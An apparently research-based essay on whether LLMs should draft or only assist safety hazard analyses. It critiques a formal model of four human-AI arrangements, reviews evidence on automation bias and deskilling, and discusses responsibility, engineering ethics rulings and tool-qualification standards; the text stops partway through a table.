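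Many of the experiments also had unusually frequent errors, such as 12 in 40 mammograms or three in six diagnoses. Errors have often been even more frequent in LLMs' hazard analyses, which may protect analysts for now, because a table full of obvious mistakes makes them suspicious. As drafts improve, errors will become rarer and analysts will have less reason to expect them. Analysts given a better draft might therefore start with more hazards listed but be less likely to find the missing ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable, so a figure from radiology can't simply be applied to a HAZOP.

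The closest controlled study suggests the opposite. In *Harnessing the power of ChatGPT to promote Construction Hazard Prevention through Design*, Uddin, Albert and Tamanna (2024) had 162 engineering students look for hazards that a building's design would create for construction workers. Those who could use ChatGPT found about 40% more hazards. But they could consult it as they worked and didn't review a finished draft. Uddin and colleagues chose the task because designers often know little about building sites, and an LLM can supply some of that knowledge. An analyst with ten years' experience of robot failures has less to gain from an LLM and more knowledge of their own that they might overlook when using one.

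An experimental design from security analysis could be adapted to test for a competence shadow. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) sets out an experiment in which people receive five realistic and five bogus threats to a computer system, and some of them can ask an LLM which are real. This tests whether people accept false threats. To adapt it, researchers would have to leave real threats off the list and count how many people notice.

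## Which arrangement does a formal model favour, and how far can it be trusted?

Siddique, an independent researcher, had no experiments on hazard analysis itself to draw on, so he compared the four arrangements using a mathematical model in a 2026 preprint. The model defines quality as the share of a system's safety issues that the final analysis identifies. In the model, quality is 0.85 for people alone and 0.65 for AI alone. From these figures, Siddique calculates that human-first analysis with AI challenge scores highest at 0.90, followed by independent parallel analysis at 0.88, auxiliary-only use at 0.84 and AI-first review at 0.68.

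He assumed every number behind these results, choosing values that seemed plausible to him given research on automation bias. He says they don't come from measurements of safety work. He also says his qualitative conclusions hold across a wide range of values. Some do, but the order of the four arrangements doesn't.

### AI-first review

The formula for AI-first review is:

Q = a + (1 − a) × [1 − (1 − αβηγh)ᵏ]

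Q is the quality of the final analysis, a is the share of issues that AI finds (0.65), h is the share that people find alone (0.85), and k is the number of reviewers. The Greek letters stand for the four effects of the competence shadow:

- α is the share of possible hazards that reviewers can still think of once they have adopted the draft's categories (0.8).
- β is the share of their effort left for searching after they have checked the draft (0.3).
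- η is the share of their own findings that they keep even though the AI lacks them (0.7).
- γ is the share of the normal time that they get (0.6).

Suppose the care robot has exactly 100 hazards. AI finds 65, and a single reviewer looks for the other 35.

| Effect added | Hazards the reviewer finds among the 35 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 94.8 |
| The draft's categories (× 0.8) | 23.8 | 88.8 |
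| Effort spent on checking (× 0.3) | 7.1 | 72.1 |
| Doubt about own findings (× 0.7) | 5.0 | 70.0 |
| Less time (× 0.6) | 3.0 | 68.0 |

The arithmetic is right, and the result is 17 fewer hazards found than by people working alone. The largest drop comes from the effort spent on checking. Siddique assumes that a reviewer with 30% of the usual effort left for searching finds 30% of the hazards they would otherwise find. This is probably too pessimistic, because people tend to find the obvious hazards early in a search.

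Siddique's conclusion can hold even if his four values are quite inaccurate. To match people alone, the reviewer has to find 20 of the 35 hazards, which takes about two-thirds of their normal ability to spot what the AI missed. His four values, multiplied together, leave the reviewer only a tenth of that ability. If the model is right about what people and AI find, AI-first review does worse than people alone whenever the reviewer keeps less than two-thirds.

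An experiment with software developers suggests that a tenth is too low, at least for code. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) had 29 developers review small programs with planted faults. Developers working unaided reported 7.7 issues on average. Those who started from a review by GPT-4 reported 11.8, including 7.1 from GPT-4 and about 4.7 of their own. Nobody shortened their time, so Siddique's other three values apply and would predict at most 1.3 additions. The count includes minor issues, and the developers might have found more than 4.7 issues outside GPT-4's list if they had never seen it.

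In the same experiment, though, reviewers who started from a GPT-4 review covered somewhat less of the code. Together they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for the unaided reviewers, because they tended to stay near the lines GPT-4 had flagged.

Siddique also miscalculates the point at which AI-first review matches people working alone. He writes that this happens once AI finds 0.74 of the issues. His own formula puts the threshold at h(1 − x) / (1 − xh), where h is the share of issues people find alone and x is the product of the four effects (0.1008). This gives 0.764 / 0.914, or about 0.84. With an AI that finds 0.74, the final analysis finds only 0.76 of the issues, so a company that relied on the published threshold would switch to AI-first review too early.

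### The other three formulas

For auxiliary-only use, the formula is:

Q = h × (1 − εδ)

Here ε is the probability of a boundary error (0.03) and δ is the share of issues it affects (0.5). The result is 0.85 × 0.985, or 0.837, so the analysts lose about one of their 85 hazards. If the boundary is badly drawn and ε rises to 0.15, the result is 0.85 × 0.925, or about 0.79, though Siddique gives 0.80. Nobody seems to have measured ε for any real set of clerical tasks.

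The formula for independent parallel analysis is:

Q = 1 − ρs − (1 − ρ) × (1 − h)ᵏ × (1 − a)

Siddique assumes that people and AI tend to fail together on a share ρ of the issues (0.3), and that they all miss such an issue with probability s (0.4). They would therefore all miss 12 of the care robot's 100 hazards. For the other 70% of issues, the formula multiplies each analyst's chance of missing a hazard (0.15) by the AI's (0.35). With three analysts, the share of hazards found is 1 − 0.12 − 0.7 × 0.15³ × 0.35, or 0.879.

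The published comparison is between these three analysts and a single person. Without AI, the same formula gives three analysts 0.878, so AI adds about a seventh of a hazard per hundred. The figure for AI-first review would also rise from 0.68 to 0.73 with three reviewers.

With one analyst and no AI, the parallel formula gives 0.775 instead of the 0.85 that the analyst is assumed to find, because Siddique subtracts the shared misses in addition to the 15% that the analyst already misses. The 0.88 is therefore not on the same scale as the other three results.

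For human-first analysis with AI challenge, the formula is:

Q = h + (1 − h) × v × (1 − r) × a

The analysts accept a share v (0.7) of the AI's valid suggestions, and r (0.3) measures how much their finished analysis narrows the AI's search. People miss 15 of the 100 hazards. The AI could find 9.75 of these if it searched freely, but it finds 6.8 after seeing the human analysis. The analysts accept 4.8 of those, which brings the total number of hazards identified to 89.8.

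Siddique's text places human-first analysis between AI-first review and parallel analysis, although human-first analysis scores 0.90 and parallel analysis 0.88. The two results also rest on incompatible assumptions. If 12 of every 100 hazards can't be found by either people or AI, no way of combining the two can find more than 88. Human-first analysis scores highest partly because its formula doesn't include such hazards.

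### When better AI changes the order

The result for auxiliary-only use doesn't depend on the share of issues AI finds, while the result for AI-first review rises almost one for one with that share. With Siddique's other values unchanged, AI-first review overtakes auxiliary-only use when AI finds about 82% of the issues. It overtakes three-analyst parallel analysis at about 87% and human-first analysis at about 91%. Tests of LLMs have used too many different tasks and measures to show what share current models would find.

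In the model, human-first analysis does better than auxiliary-only use at any level of AI ability. Even if the AI finds nothing, the analysts stay at 0.85, while boundary errors reduce auxiliary-only use to 0.837. This comparison isn't quite fair, because a team that asks AI for gaps will probably also let it format the tables, which exposes the team to the same boundary errors. Those errors would lower human-first analysis from 0.898 to 0.884, which is still above 0.837.

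### The effect of a deadline

That lead depends on giving the analysts enough time. Siddique writes that time pressure affects the analysts' initial work in human-first analysis, but his formula leaves it out. He also mentions a time factor of 0.85 for parallel analysis, which is missing from the formula too.

Suppose the same 15% cut applies to human-first analysis, because managers expect the AI to catch whatever the analysts miss. The analysts' detection rate then falls from 0.85 to 0.7225. The AI's suggestions raise the total to 0.81, which is still below the 0.84 of an unhurried team that uses AI only for auxiliary work. Any cut of more than about 10% in the analysts' detection rate puts human-first analysis behind that team. If both teams face the 15% cut, auxiliary-only use drops to 0.71 and human-first analysis leads again.

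Applying the same time pressure to every arrangement changes the ranking more than Siddique's paper suggests.

| Cut in people's detection rate | AI-first review | Auxiliary-only use | Parallel analysis, three analysts | Human-first analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 15% | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

Siddique cuts people's detection rate by 40%, but only under AI-first review. The cut makes little difference there, because the AI has already supplied 65 hazards and the reviewer adds few. Under auxiliary-only use, where people have to find every hazard, the same cut would sharply reduce the number of hazards found. If both arrangements took the same cut, AI-first review would overtake auxiliary-only use at about 17%.

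Siddique treats the arrangements differently because he attributes tighter schedules to fast AI drafts, but analysts can run out of time without AI. The model also assumes that 60% of the time yields 60% of the hazards, which again leaves out how much people find early on. Even so, a company that adopts the restriction and then cuts the analysts' hours can't rely on the 0.84.

### Do people find 85% of hazards?

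The two hospital studies that allow a comparison suggest a much lower figure. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) reports two workshops on a clinic that monitors patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. One group of five staff answered "what if" questions for two hours and listed 61 risks. A matched group of five spent six hours on a healthcare version of FMEA and listed 72.

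To estimate how many risks both groups had missed, Potts and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to count animals. If the second group finds 37% of the risks on the first group's list, it has probably found about 37% of all the risks. They counted partial matches as half and estimated a total of about 190 risks. Each group had found roughly a third of these, and together they had found about 58%.

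Even the estimate of 190 may be too low. Both groups worked from the same diagram of the clinic's tasks, which covered only those within the service. They largely missed problems in communication with family doctors, which earlier investigations had identified as a key risk. When two groups miss the same kinds of problems, their lists overlap more than they should and the estimated total is too low.

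These were short workshops for people who had never used the methods, and nine of the ten participants wanted more time. Experienced safety engineers with several weeks would surely do better. But the hospital teams that Shebl and colleagues studied followed the standard FMEA steps and had still listed the kinds of failure behind only 59% of the reported incidents.

If people find 0.59 of the hazards and AI still finds 0.65, human-first analysis scores 0.72, AI-first review 0.67 and auxiliary-only use 0.58. But the human figure should not be lowered alone, because an AI tested against the same fuller list of hazards would probably score lower too. If the AI's share falls in proportion, to 0.45, the original order returns, with human-first analysis at 0.68, auxiliary-only use at 0.58 and AI-first review at 0.48. The comparison therefore depends less on how many hazards people find than on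 how many they find relative to AI, so a researcher has to measure people and AI on the same system.

### Hazards that both people and AI miss

The individual detection rates of human analysts and AI don't determine how much AI can add. Writing about doctors and LLMs in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) argue that a second reasoner reduces error only to the extent that it fails differently from the first.

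Analysts who find 85 of the care robot's 100 hazards miss 15. Siddique's human-first formula assumes that an AI searching freely would find 65% of those 15, the same share as it finds of all hazards. But the 15 are presumably harder to find. If the AI finds only 2 of them, it adds little, however well it does on the other 85. A weaker AI that finds 20 hazards in total, including 8 of the 15, would be more useful. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) makes a similar argument about laboratory safety, that a system that detects few hazards may still be of substantial benefit if people tend to miss those hazards.

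An older model deals with this better. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) examines software that marks suspicious features on mammograms. When the reader and the software search separately, the chance that both miss a cancer is the product of their individual miss rates plus a covariance, which is positive if they tend to miss the same cases. For the care robot, with miss rates of 0.15 for people and 0.35 for the AI, both would miss about 5 hazards in 100 if their errors were unrelated. If the AI missed everything that people miss, both would miss 15, and merging the lists would add no hazards to the human one.

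Strigini and colleagues also show that software with a higher average detection rate can help readers less. In their invented but realistic example, 90% of cancers are easy to detect and 10% are difficult. The software misses 7% of the easy ones and 41% of the difficult ones, and readers who use it miss 18.9% of all cancers. Suppose its designers can cut its misses tenfold for only one of the two kinds. Doing so for easy cancers raises the software's average detection rate from about 90% to 95%, but readers still miss 18.7% of all cancers because they usually spot the easy ones anyway. Doing so for difficult cancers raises the software's average only to 93%, but readers' misses fall to 17.1%.

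Siddique's model uses a single figure for AI ability, so it doesn't distinguish finding common hazards from finding unusual ones. An LLM could pass the 0.82 crossover by getting better at finding hazards that every analyst lists, and its draft would then score well while still missing the unusual ones.

It is hard to benefit from combining human and AI judgements, even when the two make different mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on safety-relevant tasks in six domains. They found considerable potential for people and AI to complement each other, but their methods of combining judgements gained little, on average, over the better source alone. People with AI assistance also corrected the AI's errors less often, even where their overall accuracy rose. Siddique models this kind of effect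 in AI-first review.

The result is less encouraging for his claim that human-first analysis beats people alone by five points, as is the finding by Vaccaro and colleagues that combinations of people and AI do worse on average than whichever of the two does better alone. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses their data and partly defends such combinations. In most of the experiments, people weren't told whether their decisions had been right, and there is tentative evidence that results were better when they were. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when people also got this feedback and with losses when they didn't. Safety analysts may wait years to find out that they missed a hazard, so they would find it hard to learn when to trust the AI.

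Siddique also expects the competence shadow to change with experience. He suggests that it may be strong at first, weaken as engineers learn to compensate, and return if they become complacent. His formulas use fixed values, so they describe at most one point in that process.

### False alarms, severity and cost

The model counts only real hazards, so an AI could add a thousand false ones to its list without lowering its score. The AI-first formula also assumes that reviewers never delete a correct entry, but readers in the mammogram example miss 14% of easy cancers even when the software has marked them correctly. If reviewers of the care robot's draft wrongly deleted a tenth of the AI's 65 hazards, the score for AI-first review would fall from 0.68 to about 0.62.

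The model also gives every hazard the same weight. Missing a fall that could break a patient's hip lowers the score as much as missing a scratch on the bed frame. An arrangement that finds 84 hazards, including all the lethal ones, is better than one that finds 90 but misses two lethal ones. The model does not distinguish between finding a hazard and rating it correctly, although Wu and colleagues found that LLMs often describe hazards plausibly and then classify the risk badly.

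The model also leaves out analysts' time, including the 30% saving on auxiliary work that Siddique mentions. In the 400-hour example, a fair comparison would give the auxiliary-only team the extra 15 hours that human-first analysis takes. Three analysts working in parallel would need far more analyst hours than either arrangement.

### How to test the model

Researchers could adapt the code-review experiment to safety analysis by replacing the planted faults with missed hazards from incident records. They could randomly assign teams to the four arrangements and give each team the same number of paid hours. They would also need a group without AI and an AI working alone. If they recorded which hazards each team found, and not only how many, they could estimate the human and AI detection rates and how much their misses overlap. Experts who didn't know which arrangement had produced an entry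 could then rate its severity and reject false alarms.

Measuring boundary errors is easier. Researchers could give an LLM a finished analysis to format and cross-reference, then have the original analysts count how many hazards, causes and ratings it changed. They should measure each task separately, because renumbering a table and summarising accident reports are unlikely to have the same error rate.

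Comparing AI-first review with people alone requires only the product of the competence shadow's four effects, not a separate measurement of each. Researchers could estimate this product by taking the hazards missing from an AI draft and dividing the number that reviewers find by the number that an unaided team finds in its normal time. Under Siddique's assumptions, this ratio is about 0.10. If it were above 0.67, AI-first review would do better than people alone even with an AI that finds only 65% of hazards.

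## What would be lost if people no longer did the core analysis?

Siddique's model compares the four arrangements only by the hazards they find. If an LLM drafted a hazard table for the care robot that was as good as the analysts' own, the model would rate the two equally. Some safety specialists think the company would still lose something by using the draft, because its engineers might understand less, lose skills and be unable to answer for the result.

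### Insight that stays out of the document

Alexander (2026), who teaches at the University of York, argues in *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens* that safety analysis is valuable because engineers discover things about the system as they do it, not because it produces hazard lists, fault trees and safety cases. He considers some of these products deeply questionable, such as the overall probability at the top of a fault tree. He also argues that nobody can judge from the finished document how much the engineers discovered.

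Suppose two companies' hazard tables both contain the row "the robot lifts before the person has gripped the handles". At the first company, an analyst wrote the row after watching patients fumble for the handles, so when a designer later proposes removing a two-second pause before the lift, the analyst sees the danger at once. At the second, an engineer approved the row in an AI draft and may not connect it with the pause. Recording the reason for the pause in the table would help people who didn't do the analysis, but an analyst can't foresee every later question.

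*Fission for Algorithms* (2025), by Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf, makes a related case about nuclear licensing. It was published by AI Now Institute, a policy research group critical of the AI industry. Guerra and Khlaaf write that licensing documents are a means of ensuring that the people responsible for a plant's risks understand and control them. They cite a British nuclear safety principle, FP.4, under which operators must demonstrate this understanding through a systematic safety assessment. Both support nuclear energy, and in AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants*, Guerra says it is safe because people spend a lot of time on licensing and on learning from what goes wrong.

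Guerra and Khlaaf criticise a Microsoft proposal in which a user asks a model to describe an image from a plant's licence renewal application. They argue that anyone who needed to ask would be unqualified to work on a licence. But the prompt is only a demonstration, and engineers might use the tool quite differently.

Much of their report depends on AI making mistakes. They expect that checking AI output properly would take longer than writing the documents without it, and cite a trial in which experienced programmers worked 19% slower with AI tools from early 2025. Better models weaken this objection but not the one about understanding.

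Their conclusions also go further than limiting AI to auxiliary roles. AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls for a federal ban on generative AI in that process, which could cover even clerical drafting. The argument from understanding doesn't justify a ban that broad. Analysts who have already worked out why the care robot's lift must wait lose no insight when an LLM numbers their table.

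Human analysis protects a plant or a patient only if the analysts pass on what they learn. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which Guerra and Khlaaf also discuss, small equipment failures led to a partial meltdown because the operators lacked the information and training to respond correctly, and deliberately suspended their most essential safety system. In an earlier study for the American regulator, human analysts had rated this type of accident among the most probable, but their findings didn't reach the operators.

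### Useful and useless struggle

The best reply to Alexander is that many analyses already produce little insight. A company may copy the hazard table from its last robot, or hire consultants who take their understanding with them when the contract ends. Replacing a copied table with an AI draft would lose little understanding, which weakens the case for protecting poor analyses. This does not justify replacing analyses that do produce insight.

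AI might also give analysts more time to think. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, asks whether people produce good cases because of the struggle or despite it. (An assurance case is structured like a safety case but can also cover other properties, such as security.) Automation does harm if engineers come to understand the system through the struggle, but it helps if the struggle comes from handling long, complicated documents. He suggests that once people understand the theories behind a case and have checked that they apply, the rest is "knitting".

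It can be hard to tell in advance which kind of struggle a task involves. Bloomfield notes that editorial problems can lead to eureka moments. He also had Google's Gemini Pro translate 285 real claims from safety cases into a simple logical notation and back into English. About 87% kept their meaning, but 36 lost or changed it. In one, "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" became "complexities". A company that treated the translation as clerical would be making a boundary error. But Bloomfield also suggests that a claim that is hard to translate may be too complex and need attention, so engineers could use the failed translations to decide which claims to think harder about.

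In another trial, he asked ChatGPT and Gemini Pro for reasons to doubt the claims in a project report. He found that the dialogue supported understanding, partly because the two models' answers rested on different assumptions about the scope of the question. The answers didn't include the objection he considered most important, although they did include the general class it belonged to. He warns that such a search can displace actual thinking and is "somewhat addictive".

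These are one expert's impressions, but they suggest that the order of human and LLM analysis matters. Bloomfield could tell that the key objection was missing because he already had it in mind. An engineer who started with the models' lists might have been satisfied with the general class of objection. The argument from understanding is therefore a good reason to have people analyse first, but a much weaker reason to stop them from consulting an LLM later.

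### Do reviewers lose the ability to review?

A reviewer will notice that a hazard table omits a patient with dementia who fights off a robot only if they think of that patient themselves. Analysts use the same skill to write the table. Those who only review AI drafts for ten years may lose it, and new recruits may never learn it.

Skill in the core analysis would still matter even if AI were as good as an expert, because experts miss hazards too. Somebody also has to judge whether the next version of the LLM is as good as the last, and researchers currently do this with lists and ratings from human experts. If nobody could produce those any more, a company would struggle to notice that an update had made its tool worse.

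The best measurements of lost skill come from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for bowel growths that may become cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. Two studies compared doctors' unaided results before and after they had been exposed to the software. The first is a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues, reviewed in Zhou's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025). The second is a Norwegian trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026).

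| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Examinations without AI | 1,443 | 3,274 |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma (a precancerous growth) or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| AI use during the second measurement | On other examination days | None |
| Detection rate before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% experienced, 31.9% inexperienced |
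| Detection rate after exposure to AI | 22.4% | 27.2% experienced, 36.3% inexperienced |

The Polish fall of six percentage points is large for doctors who had each performed over 2,000 colonoscopies, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5. The study was observational, and the before and after groups differed in patients' sex and use of sedation. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but Zhou notes that they didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could strongly affect the result. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London also cautions against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

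The Polish researchers told The Hospitalist they were surprised that the fall was larger at centres with higher starting rates. They took this as a sign that even skilled doctors can be affected, but unusually high rates also tend to drop back by chance. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so any loss was probably in detecting less dangerous growths.

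The Norwegian trial found no significant change in either group after the software was removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. Alternatively, the Norwegian doctors may have become worse at spotting polyps under 5 mm, which the trial didn't count. The trial also doesn't rule out a modest loss among experienced doctors, because its confidence interval includes both a 24% fall in their odds of finding a polyp and a 12% rise. Of the 13 doctors, six did worse after the AI period, five did better and two stayed about the same.

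Learners may even benefit from the software. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors' detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had it. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that trainees who learned with such software later performed better colonoscopies, but the study covered only six doctors.

The evidence that AI erodes skill is weak even in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats single or confounded studies like the Polish one as suggesting a hypothesis, not establishing it. Applying the result to engineers adds more uncertainty, because colonoscopy is a visual search that a doctor repeats hundreds of times, while a hazard analysis takes weeks and draws on knowledge of how machines and people behave. Zhou also mentions an experiment in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT showed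 less brain activity than those who didn't use AI. Writing is closer to safety analysis, but lower brain activity during a task doesn't show that people have lost the ability to do it.

A loss of skill is harder to notice in safety engineering than in medicine. A hospital can notice a fall from 28% to 22% because its doctors perform so many examinations. A robot company that carries out four analyses a year, with no complete list of hazards to check any of them against, might not notice its analysts losing skill. Some precaution is therefore reasonable even though the evidence is thin.

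### Practice instead of restriction

Even if AI did much of the core analysis, analysts could keep up their skills through deliberate practice, as pilots and surgeons do in simulators. The care robot's makers could have people do one analysis in four without AI. They could also have analysts assess the design of an old product and then read its incident reports. The analysts would learn within days what they had missed, which rarely happens in ordinary work.

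If maintaining analysts' skill were the only concern, a company could require them to do a set share of analyses by hand, such as one in four, without restricting AI on every project. At 240 hours of core work per analysis, this would take 240 hours of manual work for every four analyses, compared with 960 hours for doing all four by hand.

The Polish study gives some reason to doubt this reply. Its doctors still performed many colonoscopies without AI, and their detection rate fell anyway. If AI caused the fall, unassisted work alone was not enough to prevent it. But that work was routine, and deliberate practice with feedback may do better. Another problem is that managers facing a deadline will cancel practice before they cancel a delivery. Having people analyse first makes practice part of the project, so it is harder to cancel.

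### Who can answer for an AI's analysis?

Suppose an LLM rates an unexpected arm movement as low severity, an engineer approves the table and the arm injures a patient. Ryan, Porter and colleagues, in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, distinguish four senses of responsibility that would apply to the case:

- **Role responsibility** is the set of duties that come with a job. The engineer had a duty to make sure that the ratings were sound.
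- **Causal responsibility** means having contributed to the outcome. Both the LLM and the engineer did.
- **Legal responsibility** means having to pay compensation, obey a court order or accept punishment. It might fall on the engineer, her employer or both.
- **Moral responsibility** means being someone whom others can properly ask to justify what happened. Whether she also deserves blame depends on the reasons she gives.

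*What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, tied moral responsibility to praise and blame. The later version replaces this with answerability, partly because good safety practice depends on people reporting problems without fear of blame. Ryan and colleagues write about AI inside products such as cars, and mention only in passing that engineers may also use it during development. Their distinctions still fit an AI-written analysis, including their view that an AI can be causally but never morally responsible, which means somebody else has to answer for its ratings.

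The engineer can answer for a single rating if she has checked the reasons behind it, but it is harder to answer for the completeness of the list. If the patient's family asks why nobody thought of socks on a polished floor, an engineer who led her own analysis can explain where her team looked and why they stopped. If she only approved a draft, she can explain why she trusted the LLM. That could be a respectable answer if the LLM had a good record on similar robots, but it would not address the family's question about the robot.

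She may also be blamed for errors that she had no real chance of catching. Ryan and colleagues call such a person a liability sink. Their main example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle, and the car's software repeatedly changed its classification of her, losing the information about her path each time. The software warned the safety driver late, and the driver, who was distracted, intervened too late. Uber had underestimated how much drivers would come to trust the system and had not monitored whether the driver was paying attention. The driver was held criminally liable for endangerment. Prosecutors had already decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled the family's civil claim.

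The driver could have watched the road, so she had some chance of catching the error. An engineer who spends her day checking 28 AI-written hazards may be in a worse position, because she has no time to look for hazards the AI missed but still has to sign the approval.

She might fare better in law than this suggests. Ryan and colleagues note that where liability depends on fault, someone who diligently followed good practice can argue that holding them liable would be unreasonable. But good practice for reviewing AI-written hazard analyses is hardly settled, so a team that has completed a HAZOP by an established method can more easily show that it was diligent.

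### Signing for simulations and subordinates

Engineers already sign for work they didn't do, such as their subordinates' reports, and sometimes for work they couldn't do, such as simulations that nobody could calculate by hand. According to the earlier paper by Ryan and colleagues, the law can also hold someone vicariously responsible for harm they didn't help to cause, although licensing rules are stricter for engineers who seal documents.

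The comparison with simulations works where engineers can test the output. They can load a real handlebar until it bends and compare the result with the simulation. No such test can establish that a hazard list is complete. Engineers also choose the question they use a simulation to answer, whereas in AI-first review the questions about the robot come from the LLM.

Subordinates are a closer match for an LLM. A junior analyst's hazard list may also be incomplete, and her manager may lack her specialist knowledge. But the manager can ask how she arrived at a rating or send her back to the care home, and she shares responsibility for her work. An LLM can give reasons when asked, but they may not explain how it arrived at the rating, and it cannot share the manager's moral responsibility. The comparison therefore supports signing for AI-written entries that an engineer has tested or worked through,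 but not approving a whole analysis because it looks competent.

Having people write the analysis doesn't guarantee accountability either. In the Tempe case, Ryan and colleagues could not trace Uber's inadequate risk assessment to any named person, and staff had worked under pressure and felt discouraged from raising safety concerns. This is the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who should answer for it. AI-first review adds the LLM's supplier and whoever wrote the prompt to those contributors. A company that keeps AI out of the core analysis still has to name the people who answer for each part and give them time to do the work.

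### Is there a case against asking AI afterwards?

All three arguments count against AI-first review. Under human-first analysis with AI challenge, people still do a full analysis, gain the insight, practise the skill and can explain their search. Independent parallel analysis also preserves most of these benefits. To justify a full restriction, supporters would have to show that asking an LLM to look for gaps afterwards is itself harmful.

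The argument from skill comes closest to showing this. Analysts may search less carefully if they know that an LLM will look for gaps afterward. The Polish doctors weren't expecting AI to check their unassisted work, so their results are only indirect evidence. A company worried about this could skip the AI step on some projects without telling analysts beforehand. It would need a full restriction only if its analysts' own lists were getting worse.

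Analysts who work through an LLM's suggestions may understand the robot better, provided there aren't so many suggestions that the analysts stop thinking for themselves. Alexander therefore asks for "great caution" in using AI for safety analysis but doesn't propose a ban.

Accountability may even count against a full restriction. Bloomfield expects that engineers, who now have to justify using AI, will in future have to justify not using it. If an LLM were as good as a second expert and could have identified the hazard of socks on the polished floor with 15 hours of extra work, the company would struggle to explain to an injured patient why it hadn't used one.

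## What do professional rules, tool standards and regulators require?

A company that has to justify using AI in a safety analysis, or not using it, can look to engineering ethics rules, software tool standards and regulators' statements. Most of these are older than LLMs and few mention hazard analysis, so applying them takes some interpretation.

### AI-drafted plans with missing safety features

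The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) represents licensed engineers in the United States, and its ethics board publishes rulings on short cases. Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, concerns an environmental engineer who has to design changes to a site's groundwater infrastructure and write a report on a contaminant. The mentor who used to check the engineer's drafts has retired, so the engineer has AI tools draft the report and the plans.

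The engineer checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching the web for copied phrases, but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client then found misaligned dimensions in the plans, which also lacked key safety features that local regulations require.

The board reached three conclusions:

- Using AI for the report was partly ethical. The checking was good enough, but the engineer had put the client's private information into an open tool without permission and had left out technical citations.
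- Using AI for the plans was not unethical in itself. Sealing them without keeping proper control over the tool and its output was.
- The engineer had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it, though engineers should consider doing so when AI plays a significant role.

The third conclusion is in tension with the board's own discussion, where the board said that AI had shaped the work so much that the code's rule on giving credit warranted disclosure. A cautious engineer would therefore disclose the use of AI.

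The second conclusion matters most for safety analysis. It is based on responsible charge, the direct control and personal decision-making that licensing rules require of an engineer who seals a document. Under NSPE's definition, the engineer must take part "from conception to completion", and an engineer who only reviews documents after someone else has prepared them does not meet this requirement.

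Read literally, this rules out the simplest form of AI-first review, in which analysts receive a finished hazard table for the care robot and then correct it. However careful they are, they are reviewing a document after it has been prepared.

However, the board did not apply the definition that literally to the report. AI wrote the first draft and the engineer reviewed it, which the board compared to checking an intern's draft. The board still found that the report had remained under the engineer's direction and control. This may be because the engineer already knew the subject, having observed the site for over a year. The client also remarked that the report seemed to have two authors, with a polished introduction and a rougher section on the monitoring data. Perhaps the engineer wrote the analysis and AI wrote the background, which would be close to the division between core and auxiliary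 work, but this isn't stated in the case.

The comparison with an intern suggests what AI-first review would need. According to the board, the engineer should set guidelines and constraints for the solution, challenge the recommendations and understand the result before accepting it. AI-first review might meet that standard if the analyst tells the LLM which patients and rooms to consider and then works through the reasons for every row. Human-first analysis with AI challenge meets it more easily, because the analysts make their own engineering decisions before consulting the LLM.

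The board took a similar position long before LLMs. In Case 90-6, about 35 years ago, it allowed engineers to seal documents produced with computer-aided design, but worried that the software could become a substitute for judgement. Case 98-3 involved a CD-ROM advertised as letting engineers design a highway even if they had never designed one. The board held that an engineer with no experience in the field could not ethically rely on the disc to offer design services.

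These rulings interpret a professional society's code and are not law. State licensing laws are binding, but their definitions of responsible charge vary, and most states exempt many engineers who work for manufacturers. The care robot's analysts may not need a licence, in which case NSPE's definition would be a good standard for them to follow but not a requirement.

### How engineers qualify a tool

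Certification bodies may also want evidence about the tool. In tool qualification, engineers show, under a safety standard, that they can rely on a software tool for a given task. This suits tools such as compilers, which turn source code into a working program. A faulty compiler can put an error into a brake controller even if the source code is correct.

Engineers in the car industry follow Part 8 of ISO 26262. Suppose an LLM drafts the FMEA for an electric parking brake and leaves out a failure in which water in a connector releases the brake on a hill.

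The engineers first describe how they will use the tool, including its inputs and expected outputs. They then ask whether a tool error could introduce a fault into a safety-related part of the car or leave one undetected. The LLM could do so by omitting a failure from the FMEA, because nobody would then design protection against it. Next, the engineers judge how likely their process is to prevent or detect such errors. The two answers determine a tool confidence level (TCL), and a higher level means the engineers need more evidence.

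| Could a tool error affect safety? | Confidence that the process prevents or detects it | Level | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Makes no difference | TCL1 | Not needed |
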